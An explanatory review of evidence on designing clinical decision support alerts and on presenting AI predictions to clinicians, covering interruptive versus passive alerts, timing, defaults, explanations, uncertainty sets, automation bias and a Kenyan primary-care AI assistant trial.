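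The trials' results differed far more than chance would explain. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points. Effects on health were much smaller. In the 30 trials that reported them, the share of patients who reached a clinical target, such as controlled blood pressure, rose by a median of 0.3 points.

Kwan and colleagues looked for features that set the successful trials apart.

| Feature | Additional effect in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
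|---|---|
| The patients were children | 14.7 (8.4 to 21.0) |
| Clinicians had to give a reason for not following the advice | 4.8 (0.1 to 9.6) |
| Clinicians could carry out the advice from within the tool | 4.4 (0.9 to 7.9) |
| The trial took place in the United States | 3.7 (0 to 7.4) |
| The trial had fewer patients than the median | 3.7 (0.2 to 7.3) |
| The designers considered alert fatigue | 1.7 (−3.5 to 6.8) |

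These figures can mislead because they compare different trials, and a hospital that builds one-click orders into its alerts may also train its staff better. When the team analysed the features together, the final model contained only two predictors of a larger effect, which were child patients and a low rate of recommended care at the start. Neither is a design feature, and together they explained almost none of the variation. Kwan and colleagues conclude that worthwhile improvement "remains largely a case of trial and error". The result for alert fatigue is inconclusive, because only 17 of the 122 trials had considered it.

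Studies that vary one feature at a time are better evidence, but there are few of them.

### Interruption or passive display

A passive display works only if the clinician looks at it. Physician's Weekly, a medical news outlet, summarised a trial of prompts about statins in which some cardiologists had to open the alert themselves and others got a pop-up. Among those who answered a later survey, 27 percent of the cardiologists who had to open the alert remembered seeing it, compared with all of those who got the pop-up.

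The clearest recent test comes from *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025), a study at neurology clinics in Nashville, Tennessee. The study used a statistical model to find patients whose estimated risk of attempting suicide within 30 days was at least 2 percent. The EHR then randomly assigned each of 596 visits to one of two displays. In one, a window opened with a prompt to assess the patient's suicide risk. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to open the same window.

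Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 42 percent of visits with the pop-up and 4 percent of visits with the passive display. They documented an assessment in 22 percent and 4 percent of visits, respectively. In the same clinics a year earlier, with neither display, the figure for similar patients was 8 percent, so the passive display may have had no effect.

The gap is very large, but each clinician saw only about four pop-ups in six months, so it is weak evidence of how clinicians would respond to an alert that appears twenty times a day. For 58 of the 121 decisions to assess, the notes had no record of an assessment, so a click can't be counted as an action. No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the following month, so the trial can't show whether the extra assessments helped anyone.

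Before this trial, the evidence on passive alerts was weak. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported positive results in every study of passive alerts it covered, but none of those studies was randomised.

Clinicians may see an alert and still disagree with it. Neither version of the statin prompt significantly changed prescribing overall, although the pop-up slightly increased it among patients who already had cardiovascular disease caused by fatty deposits in the arteries. Some cardiologists could not tell why the prompts appeared for patients who already took a statin. *Interruptive Electronic Alerts for Choosing Wisely Recommendations* reports a randomised trial of five pop-ups meant to discourage unnecessary care, including one on sinusitis. The pop-ups did not detectably change the overall rate of unwanted orders.

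Another sinusitis pop-up did better. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a hospital system first ran the alert silently and then switched it on. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7 to 30 percent. Supportive care for sinusitis, the comparison, hardly changed, so a general improvement in how doctors treated the illness is an unlikely explanation. But a before-and-after study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The two alerts' results may differ because doctors find it easier to switch to a better prescription than to order nothing.

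### Timing

Many alerts appear when a clinician opens the chart, often before there is any decision to make. A junior doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues explained why such alerts get dismissed: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". An alert at signing appears after the doctor has chosen the drug, dose and quantity and may have explained them to the patient, so a change means redoing that work.

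*Right Idea, Wrong Time* (2025) describes an American health system that changed when three of its alerts appear. It moved an HIV screening reminder to when doctors order laboratory tests. The reminder then appeared 87 percent less often, yet monthly screening orders rose from 3,561 to 4,547. A doctor who is already ordering blood tests can easily add one more. The health system also silenced an administrative alert for four hours after each appearance, which cut its frequency by 86 percent without reducing compliance. The third alert, about discrepancies in a child's head size, had been appearing during video visits, and the health system limited it to in-person visits. None of these changes had a control group.

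Timing can also mean spreading a request over several visits. *Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 201 primary care doctors in Massachusetts and 1,146 of their patients aged 65 or over, who took sedatives or other drugs that are often unsuitable at that age. One group of doctors received a prompt at the first visit only to start a conversation about stopping the drug, then a prompt at the next visit to stop it. Another group received the prompt to stop the drug at the first visit and a reminder in their inbox four weeks later.

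Doctors stopped or tapered at least one drug for 36.8 percent of patients in the first group and 34.3 percent in the second, compared with 26.8 percent under usual care. Both increases were statistically significant, though the second was only barely so. The difference between the two groups is too small to show that the gradual approach is better. A plausible reason both worked is that they prompted doctors a second time at a planned moment. Few doctors will take a patient off sleeping pills at the end of a visit about something else.

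### Severity tiers

If all alerts look alike, a clinician has to read each one to find out whether it matters. Severity tiers are meant to prevent this by making alerts for the most dangerous drug interactions look or behave differently. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues compared two academic hospitals in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (2009). Both hospitals used the same interaction-checking service, but only one sorted its alerts into tiers.

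| Interaction alerts | Complied with, tiered hospital | Complied with, untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The tiered hospital used hard stops for the most severe interactions, so doctors could not override those alerts, and the figure of 100 percent doesn't show whether the alerts persuaded them. Hard stops can also be dangerous, and researchers ended a trial of one early because it delayed treatment. The moderate tier is more informative because doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts. Compliance was almost three times as high at the tiered hospital, though the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

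A slide from a presentation of the results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that doctors at the tiered hospital complied more often because fewer alerts interrupted them. If so, the benefit came from not interrupting doctors for minor alerts. A hospital that adds three colours to its pop-ups but still interrupts doctors for all of them should expect a much smaller benefit.

Tiers also need a sound ranking. Experts quoted in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* point out that companies that sell knowledge bases rate each interaction for a generic case because they have no information about individual patients. The companies and health systems also don't agree on how many levels to use.

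### Ready-made orders and alternatives

When a warning only flags a problem with an order, the doctor still has to close the window, find a substitute and enter a new dose. A button that does these steps removes most of the work, which is consistent with the 4.4 points in the analysis by Kwan and colleagues.

In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) found that doctors were more likely to choose a suggested treatment when they were offered more than one. Designers have often assumed that an alert should offer only one alternative, because a famous experiment had found that doctors given two were more likely to keep their original plan. The 2025 study gave 402 American doctors two written cases. In one, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested an NSAID instead.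 When the alert listed one NSAID, 30.5 percent of doctors switched. When it listed two, three or four, 56.4 percent did. In the other case, a patient with a painful hip was due for referral to a surgeon, and the doctor could also try a new NSAID. When offered one NSAID, 57.5 percent of doctors tried it, and when offered two, 67.8 percent tried one.

Offering more than two alternatives made no difference. In the opioid case, 55 percent of doctors switched with two alternatives, 59 percent with three and 55 percent with four. This pattern helps to rule out careless clicking, because doctors who chose at random would have picked an alternative 50 percent of the time with one on offer, 67 percent with two and 80 percent with four. A likelier explanation is that some doctors disliked the first drug and accepted the second. Still, these were paid volunteers with imaginary patients, and nobody has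 shown that the effect holds in a busy clinic.

### Defaults and the order of options

Defaults and list order can influence clinicians' choices without an alert. A default takes effect unless the clinician changes it. Placing an option at the top of a list has a weaker influence, but it still helps because busy people tend to take the first acceptable item.

Geisinger Health's *Improving Hypertension Management Through Preference List Defaults* is a planned randomised trial of list order in 50 American clinics, listed in the trial registry as not yet enrolling. It covers two-drug blood pressure pills, which doctors may overlook in a long list. Geisinger will add "(PREFERRED)" to the start of the pills' names. In Epic's software, the opening bracket also moves them to the top of the list. If a doctor searches for the second drug in the combination, the label appears but the pill stays lower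 down, so those searches may show the effect of the label alone.

### Required reasons

Having to justify an override makes ignoring the advice slower and leaves a record that others can read, and both could make a doctor reconsider. Kwan and colleagues found a gain of 4.8 points, but the confidence interval almost reaches zero.

Poor lists of override reasons probably weaken the effect. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* found 177 different reasons across ten American sites. One site offered three reasons and another offered 100, and many had nothing to do with drug interactions. Doctors also don't always do what they select. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) found evidence of monitoring in only 36 percent of cases where doctors had overridden an alert by promising to monitor the patient.

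### Wording, colour and length

Clinicians spend little time on an alert. In the sinusitis study, they took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the pop-up. At about four words a second, that is enough time to read about 28 words, including the title and the buttons.

Designers have plenty of advice on how to use those words. *The Elements of Style for Interruptive Electronic Health Record Alerts* (Pourian, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) presents a guide to short titles, colour, emphasis, response buttons and ways to opt out, which the University of California, San Francisco, has adopted. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* pairs each principle with the mistakes it should prevent.

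There is much less evidence that any particular wording or colour changes what clinicians do. Most studies describe their alerts too briefly for reviewers to isolate such details, but hospitals could test them cheaply. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a trial of a pop-up about fluid restriction at University College Hospital in London, in which the EHR found the patients and assigned them at random, with no dedicated research team. The same method could compare two titles for one alert.

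### Data about the patient

A rule that checks the patient's test results can avoid triggering an alert when the danger is remote. InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable* gives the example of ACE inhibitors, a group of blood pressure drugs, taken with potassium supplements. Together they can raise potassium to a level that disturbs the heartbeat. The software looks up the patient's last potassium result and strengthens or weakens the alert accordingly.

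Tailoring alerts to the type of ward can also help. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* summarises a trial with 9,887 patients in Dutch intensive care units, where many standard warnings are pointless because staff already watch patients closely. The units began showing alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Patients then received 12 to 14 percent fewer of these combinations, and staff properly monitored more of those still given. The trial measured the drugs patients received, whereas most studies of alert design measure what doctors click.

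*Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) examined what predicts whether clinicians use decision support at all. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, average uptake was 34 percent. It was higher where developers had formally checked the patient data behind the advice, and where they had dealt with other obstacles to the change they wanted. For example, a doctor may agree that a patient needs a scan but be unable to get an appointment for one, which better screen design can't fix.

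### Why pop-ups came last in one review

*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) compared designs across 39 articles on drug alerts. Prescribers accepted 39 percent of the advice that came in interruptive windows and 62 percent of the advice delivered in other ways. This seems to contradict the suicide screening trial, where the pop-up worked much better.

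The two studies compared different things, since none of the seven alternatives that Hussain and colleagues analysed was a passive display like the one in Nashville. In four, the alert went to a pharmacist, who advised the prescriber. Two used fax or post, and in one the prescriber started the check. Tailoring alerts to clinical role was the only approach that appeared to raise acceptance, and that finding rests on a visual comparison of results from four studies.

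Hussain and colleagues offer three explanations for the pharmacists' success. Pharmacists word their advice more politely than alerts shown in red windows and capital letters, doctors are used to consulting them about drugs, and they leave out advice that doesn't apply to the patient. Leaving out irrelevant advice can raise the acceptance rate without changing any prescription. Suppose a system produces 100 alerts, of which 20 matter, and the doctor would act on 14 of those 20. If all 100 go to the doctor, the acceptance rate is 14 percent. If a pharmacist passes on only the 20, it is 70 percent. The doctor acts on the same 14 alerts in both cases, so patients are no safer, but the pharmacist spares the doctor 80 interruptions.

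In this review, tiers, shortcut buttons and required reasons for overriding an alert did not appear to help, possibly because designers added them to the same irrelevant alerts. A doctor with good grounds to override a warning will still override it when it is orange or has a button for a substitute the patient doesn't need, and requiring a reason then only adds a click.

The review could also have missed real benefits. Only 15 of the studies in the main comparison used pop-ups, and many of those combined several features. Acceptance rates also depend on how researchers count. Some count only clicks inside the alert, while others also search the record for later changes to the prescription. Three studies did both, and the second method gave higher rates: 41 percent instead of 26, 66 instead of 40, and 47 instead of 18. Hussain and colleagues compared features using the second method, which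 counts an alert as accepted even if the doctor closes the window and changes the dose by hand. A shortcut button that only saves this doctor time therefore has no effect on the result.

### A COVID pop-up replaced by an order panel

Early in the pandemic, the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York introduced a red pop-up that prompted clinicians to order infection precautions for patients who might have COVID. It appeared when a clinician opened the chart of anyone who had reported a possible symptom. By 2022 it was the most frequent interruptive alert in the health system, appearing a median of 8,206 times a week, but clinicians ordered the precautions for only 23 percent of admitted patients with symptoms. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes three attempts to improve it.

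In October 2022 the hospital added a "Not on Care Team" button, because the alert often reached people who weren't treating the patient. The number of alerts went up. The button closed the alert but did not stop it from reappearing the next time the same person opened the chart.

In February 2023 the hospital changed the alert to require two symptoms instead of one. This reduced the number of alerts, but the share of symptomatic patients with precautions fell to 14 percent.

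In March 2023 it removed the pop-up from emergency departments, wards and urgent care, and changed the order form for the COVID test instead. When a doctor orders the test and records that the patient has symptoms, the form now adds the precautions automatically unless someone has already ordered them. Alerts fell by more than 80 percent, to 1,449 a week, and the share of symptomatic patients with precautions rose to 61 percent. Doctors had been ordering precautions an average of 19.7 minutes after the test, but after the change they ordered them about a minute before it.

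The pop-up stayed in outpatient clinics, where staff needed to move possible COVID patients out of the waiting room quickly. The study had no control group, and vaccination and infection rates changed during it. But the use of precautions rose immediately after a change that directly affected how doctors ordered them, which makes coincidence less likely.

The Rochester team calls the new order form passive decision support, and it doesn't interrupt the doctor's work. But unlike the side panel in the suicide screening trial, which gave clinicians information and left them to notice it, the form did the task for them when they were thinking about COVID. Its success is evidence for good timing and a strong default more than for passive displays in general.

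### Rewriting a bad alert

Designers often use a checklist called the "five rights" of decision support, which asks whether an alert has suitable content, recipient, format, channel and timing. The following invented example applies it to the interaction between ACE inhibitors and potassium.

A patient takes lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor. She also used to take furosemide, which lowers potassium, along with potassium chloride tablets to replace the loss. A colleague stopped the furosemide on 2 March but left the tablets on her list. Her doctor is now renewing her prescriptions. Yesterday's blood test showed a potassium level of 5.4 mmol/L, which is too high. When the doctor signs the renewals, this window opens along with two others:

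> WARNING: DRUG INTERACTION
>
> Concurrent administration of potassium-containing products and angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitors may produce additive effects, including elevation of serum potassium, which in predisposed patients may lead to cardiac arrhythmia. Monitor serum potassium as clinically indicated.
>
> OK / Cancel

The alert takes about nine seconds to read and contains nothing about this patient. The same alert appears for everyone who takes both drugs, most of whom have normal potassium. It is also unclear whether "Cancel" cancels the order for the tablets or dismisses the warning.

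The first change is that the rule now looks up the latest potassium result and its date. If the result is recent and normal, the doctor sees only a line of text beside the order. If there is no recent result, the line comes with a blood test ready to order. The window opens only if potassium is above a limit set by the hospital's own doctors, here 5.0. The message gives the result and mentions the furosemide, because the doctor has probably missed it.

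Next, the software checks who is using the chart. Only the person renewing the prescription sees the window, not a nurse who opens the chart to record a weight. Rochester's experience shows that this check has to happen before the window opens, because a button for people who shouldn't have seen it comes too late.

The window also appears earlier, when the doctor selects the potassium tablets instead of at signing. The doctor has not yet committed to the renewal at that point, and the other two alerts no longer appear alongside the window.

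The prescribing screen is the right channel for the alert, because the doctor might not read an inbox message until after the patient has collected the tablets. The inbox is suitable for the result of the repeat blood test, because nobody needs to act on it until it arrives.

The last change is to the format. The new window reads:

> Potassium already high: 5.4 mmol/L yesterday
>
> Potassium chloride with lisinopril could raise it further. Furosemide stopped 2 March.
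>
> Stop potassium chloride / Renew anyway

The message is 18 words long and takes less than five seconds to read. Each button is now labelled with its effect. "Stop potassium chloride" also orders a repeat blood test unless the doctor unticks it. "Renew anyway" opens a list of three reasons: a newer result is normal, the patient is taking furosemide again, or another reason that the doctor types in. Anyone can check the first two against the record. "Will monitor" is not on the list because a doctor who intends to monitor the patient can order the blood test instead.

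Unlike the old rule, the new one would show the doctor a line of text instead of a window if the patient had her blood test at an outside laboratory and the result never reached the EHR. The hospital should therefore find out how often results are missing before it relies on them. It should then judge the new alert by how many patients with high potassium still go home with potassium tablets, rather than by the number of clicks.

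## How should a model's prediction be worded and explained?

A predictive model produces a number, and the hospital or software company decides what clinicians see. Suppose a 71-year-old man had bowel surgery two days ago. His pulse is 112, his white cell count is slightly raised, and a model estimates an 18 percent chance that he will develop sepsis within 24 hours. The table shows this prediction in seven formats.

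| Format | What the doctor sees | What the doctor still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 62 out of 100 | What 62 means, since it isn't a 62 percent risk |
| Probability | 18% chance of sepsis within 24 hours | Whether 18 percent is high enough to act on, and whether the model is well calibrated in this hospital |
| Colour band | Amber | Whether he is near the top or the bottom of the band |
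| Flag | "High risk of sepsis" | How high the risk is and what to do about it |
| Recommended action | "Take blood cultures and start antibiotics" | Why, and whether the advice takes account of everything the doctor knows |
| Contributing factors | Pulse, white cell count, recent surgery | Whether these point to sepsis or to something else |
| Uncertainty | "Sepsis: can't confirm or rule out" | Which further test would settle the question |

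Colour bands are quick to read but discard information. If amber covers risks from 10 to 30 percent, patients at 11 and 29 percent get the same colour, but patients at 29 and 31 percent get different ones. A recommended action also contains a value judgement, for example that an 18 percent risk justifies antibiotics. The similar-patient diagrams described earlier give percentages and also rank the treatments by colour.

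Contributing factors are easy to misread. A fast pulse and a raised white cell count are common after any operation, so a list containing them fits a normal recovery as well as sepsis. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 review, warns that clinicians may mistake such factors for causes when they are only correlations. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Seeing that factor would help a doctor notice that the model was using what staff already knew. But a sensible-looking list doesn't show that a prediction is right, because the main factors behind a model's correct and incorrect predictions may overlap, according to *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*.

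### Recommending or describing

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people follow a biased model more readily when it recommends an action than when it only describes a risk. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 lay people online. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether each summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

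One group of participants got no AI advice. The other four got advice from either an unbiased model or a biased one, worded either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The biased model suggested the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The team made it by training GPT-2, an early language model, on just 2,000 short example sentences.

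The table gives the odds of a call to the police for African-American men relative to white men, and for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the summary did not mention. A value of 1 means no difference, and values in bold are statistically significant.

| Advice | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Lay people: African-American | Lay people: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
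| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | **1.54** | **1.49** | **1.55** | **1.72** |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Participants showed no significant bias when they decided on their own, but they took on the model's bias when it recommended an action. Clinical training did little to prevent this. When the biased model gave flags instead of recommendations, participants showed no significant bias, with or without clinical training.

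Adam and colleagues also measured how much the advice changed decisions. A recommendation from the biased model to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.82, while a flag from the same model multiplied them by 0.87, which is indistinguishable from no effect. If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 40 percent of cases, the recommendation would raise that to about 65 percent, and the flag would leave it near 40 percent.

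Adam and colleagues suggest that a flag leaves people enough room to correct the model's mistakes. A recommendation names one of the two options on the screen, so a participant can follow it without thinking about violence. A flag prompts the participant to think about violence, and they then have to read the summary to decide whether it is a concern. However, the number of messages could also explain the result. When the model advised sending medical help, the recommendation groups saw a message, while the other groups just saw no flag. Participants who saw recommendations therefore got more messages as well as firmer ones.

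The experiment is also weaker evidence about bias than the bold figures suggest. Each group had only 80 to 90 clinicians, so the range of plausible values for the biased flag (0.76 to 1.65 for African-American men) overlaps heavily with the range for the biased recommendation (1.06 to 2.25). The difference in how strongly clinicians followed the two kinds of advice is much clearer, because the ranges for that measure don't overlap. The summaries stated race outright, which may have put participants on their guard. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name or an accent might have revealed the participants' own biases.

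Flags also reduce the influence of good advice. When the model was unbiased, a recommendation multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. For lay people, the unbiased flag had no significant effect. A system that only describes leaves the next step to a busy clinician, who may not know what to do or may assume that someone else will do it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, advises that a tool without a linked action is rarely ready for practice. A description can still work as an instruction if hospital policy requires staff to act on it, for example by calling an emergency team for every patient with a red score.

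### Do explanations expose a wrong prediction?

A clinician who can see why a model reached its answer might notice when the reason is bad. This is partly why regulators have encouraged or required developers to show the basis of their software's advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

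Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, viewed their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Each participant judged two cases without a model and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model for three of those six. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the participants also saw a heat map highlighting the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

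| Model | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0 percent. The heat maps reduced the drop caused by the biased models by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). According to The Hospitalist, most of the drop was a loss of specificity.

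The team had made the biased models' explanations easy to recognize as bad, with heat maps that highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, such as low-density bones in patients over 80. Jabbour expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions, but they didn't. One likely reason is that a heat map shows which areas influenced a prediction but not how, so a clinician has to know how such maps work to find a bright patch over a rib suspicious.

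The model's mistakes lowered participants' accuracy more than its good predictions raised it. If the effects without heat maps carried over to a real hospital, the harm from a model that was biased for one patient in five would cancel its benefit for the other four. This estimate is rough because the participants answered an online survey and had no real patient to examine.

Newer research still gives little support for heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only 16 percent of its studies as having low risk of bias. In the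 most rigorous of these, 118 participants preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. But the participants were not clinicians, and trusting a model more only helps when the model is right.

Citing sources is another way to explain a language model's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to the passages it found. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and gave a final answer.

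The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers. The citations were useful evidence. CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting citation, and 65.8 percent of the time when they did not. But citations caused problems when they seemed to support a wrong answer.

| Situation | No citation seemed supportive | At least one citation seemed supportive |
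|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign supportive citations at random, and doctors who were already convinced by CORA's answer may have read the citation more generously. Even so, the pattern gives designers reason to doubt that references make advice safe. A clinician who checks a citation may confirm that it matches the answer without asking whether it applies to the patient.

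### Showing uncertainty

A model can also show how unsure it is. One method, conformal prediction, replaces the single most likely answer with a set of answers that remain plausible. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* states the guarantee as

P(ŷ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − α

where ŷ is the correct answer, S is the set, and α is the error rate the developers accept. With α at 10 percent, the set contains the correct answer for at least 90 percent of patients.

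In one version of the method, developers set cutoffs using past patients whose outcomes they know. Suppose 90 percent of those who developed sepsis had a predicted risk of at least 12 percent, and 90 percent of those who did not had a predicted risk of 25 percent or less. The software then includes "sepsis" in the set whenever the risk is 12 percent or more, and "no sepsis" whenever it is 25 percent or less. A patient at 5 percent gets only "no sepsis", one at 40 percent gets only "sepsis", and the man recovering from bowel surgery, at 18 percent, gets both.

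That double answer means the measurements don't resolve the question. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a 2026 study of lung cancer, explains such ambiguous sets this way. A doctor could misread the answer as a failure of the software or as a sign that the patient is probably fine. The right response is closer monitoring or another test rather than a change of treatment. For the surgical patient, that could mean a lactate test and another look in two hours.

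A display can easily hide the guarantee's limits. The guarantee holds only on average over many patients, and only if they resemble the past patients, so it can fail when a hospital imports the model from elsewhere. It can also be nearly worthless for a rare condition unless developers handle patients with and without the condition separately. If 5 percent of patients develop sepsis, software that always answers "no sepsis" is right for 95 percent of patients but misses every case. Sets can also be too wide. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, a 2026 study that compared such sets with several experts' judgements, the sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

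*Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* argues that predictions without uncertainty information encourage users to accept them passively. That is plausible, but no published trial appears to have shown that clinicians resist wrong advice better when they see a prediction set. The failure of heat maps is a reason to test the idea before relying on it.

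### How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Doctors follow wrong advice from newer models too, even after training. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors received six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

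Doctors who received the faulty advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is an average over all six cases. If the three cases with correct advice were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

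Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

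Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, and corrected a mistake in 29. Time pressure did not make switches to a wrong suggestion more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. In the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful wrong prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent.

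These percentages depend heavily on how often the model is wrong. The lung model made only 120 wrong predictions, so about a tenth of them misled a pathologist. To judge how vulnerable its staff are, a hospital should therefore look at the share of wrong advice they follow, as well as the share of all decisions that go wrong.

Studies that stage errors may also exaggerate the danger in daily work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes apart, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors evidently didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but an occasional wrong suggestion could have influenced a decision without showing up in this comparison. The *International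 AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Clinicians can also trust a model too little. Medical Economics reports that about 75 percent of studies on the subject found that people overrode a computer's advice even after being told it was more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. In a 2026 randomised trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so some of its good advice must have gone unused.

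### AI Consult in Nairobi

AI Consult is an assistant used by Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship rather than a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool and its first large test. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

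An earlier version of the software responded only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits. The new version runs in the background and sends the record so far to the model whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
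- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it as it is.

Penda reached this design by trial and error. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Penda set the severity levels by writing examples into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs trigger a red warning, but gaps in the patient's history usually don't, because early versions produced too many red warnings about them.

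From January to April 2025, Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics to receive AI Consult. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and independent doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes of 5,666 of them. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32 percent fewer errors in taking the history, 10 percent fewer in ordering tests, 16 percent fewer in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

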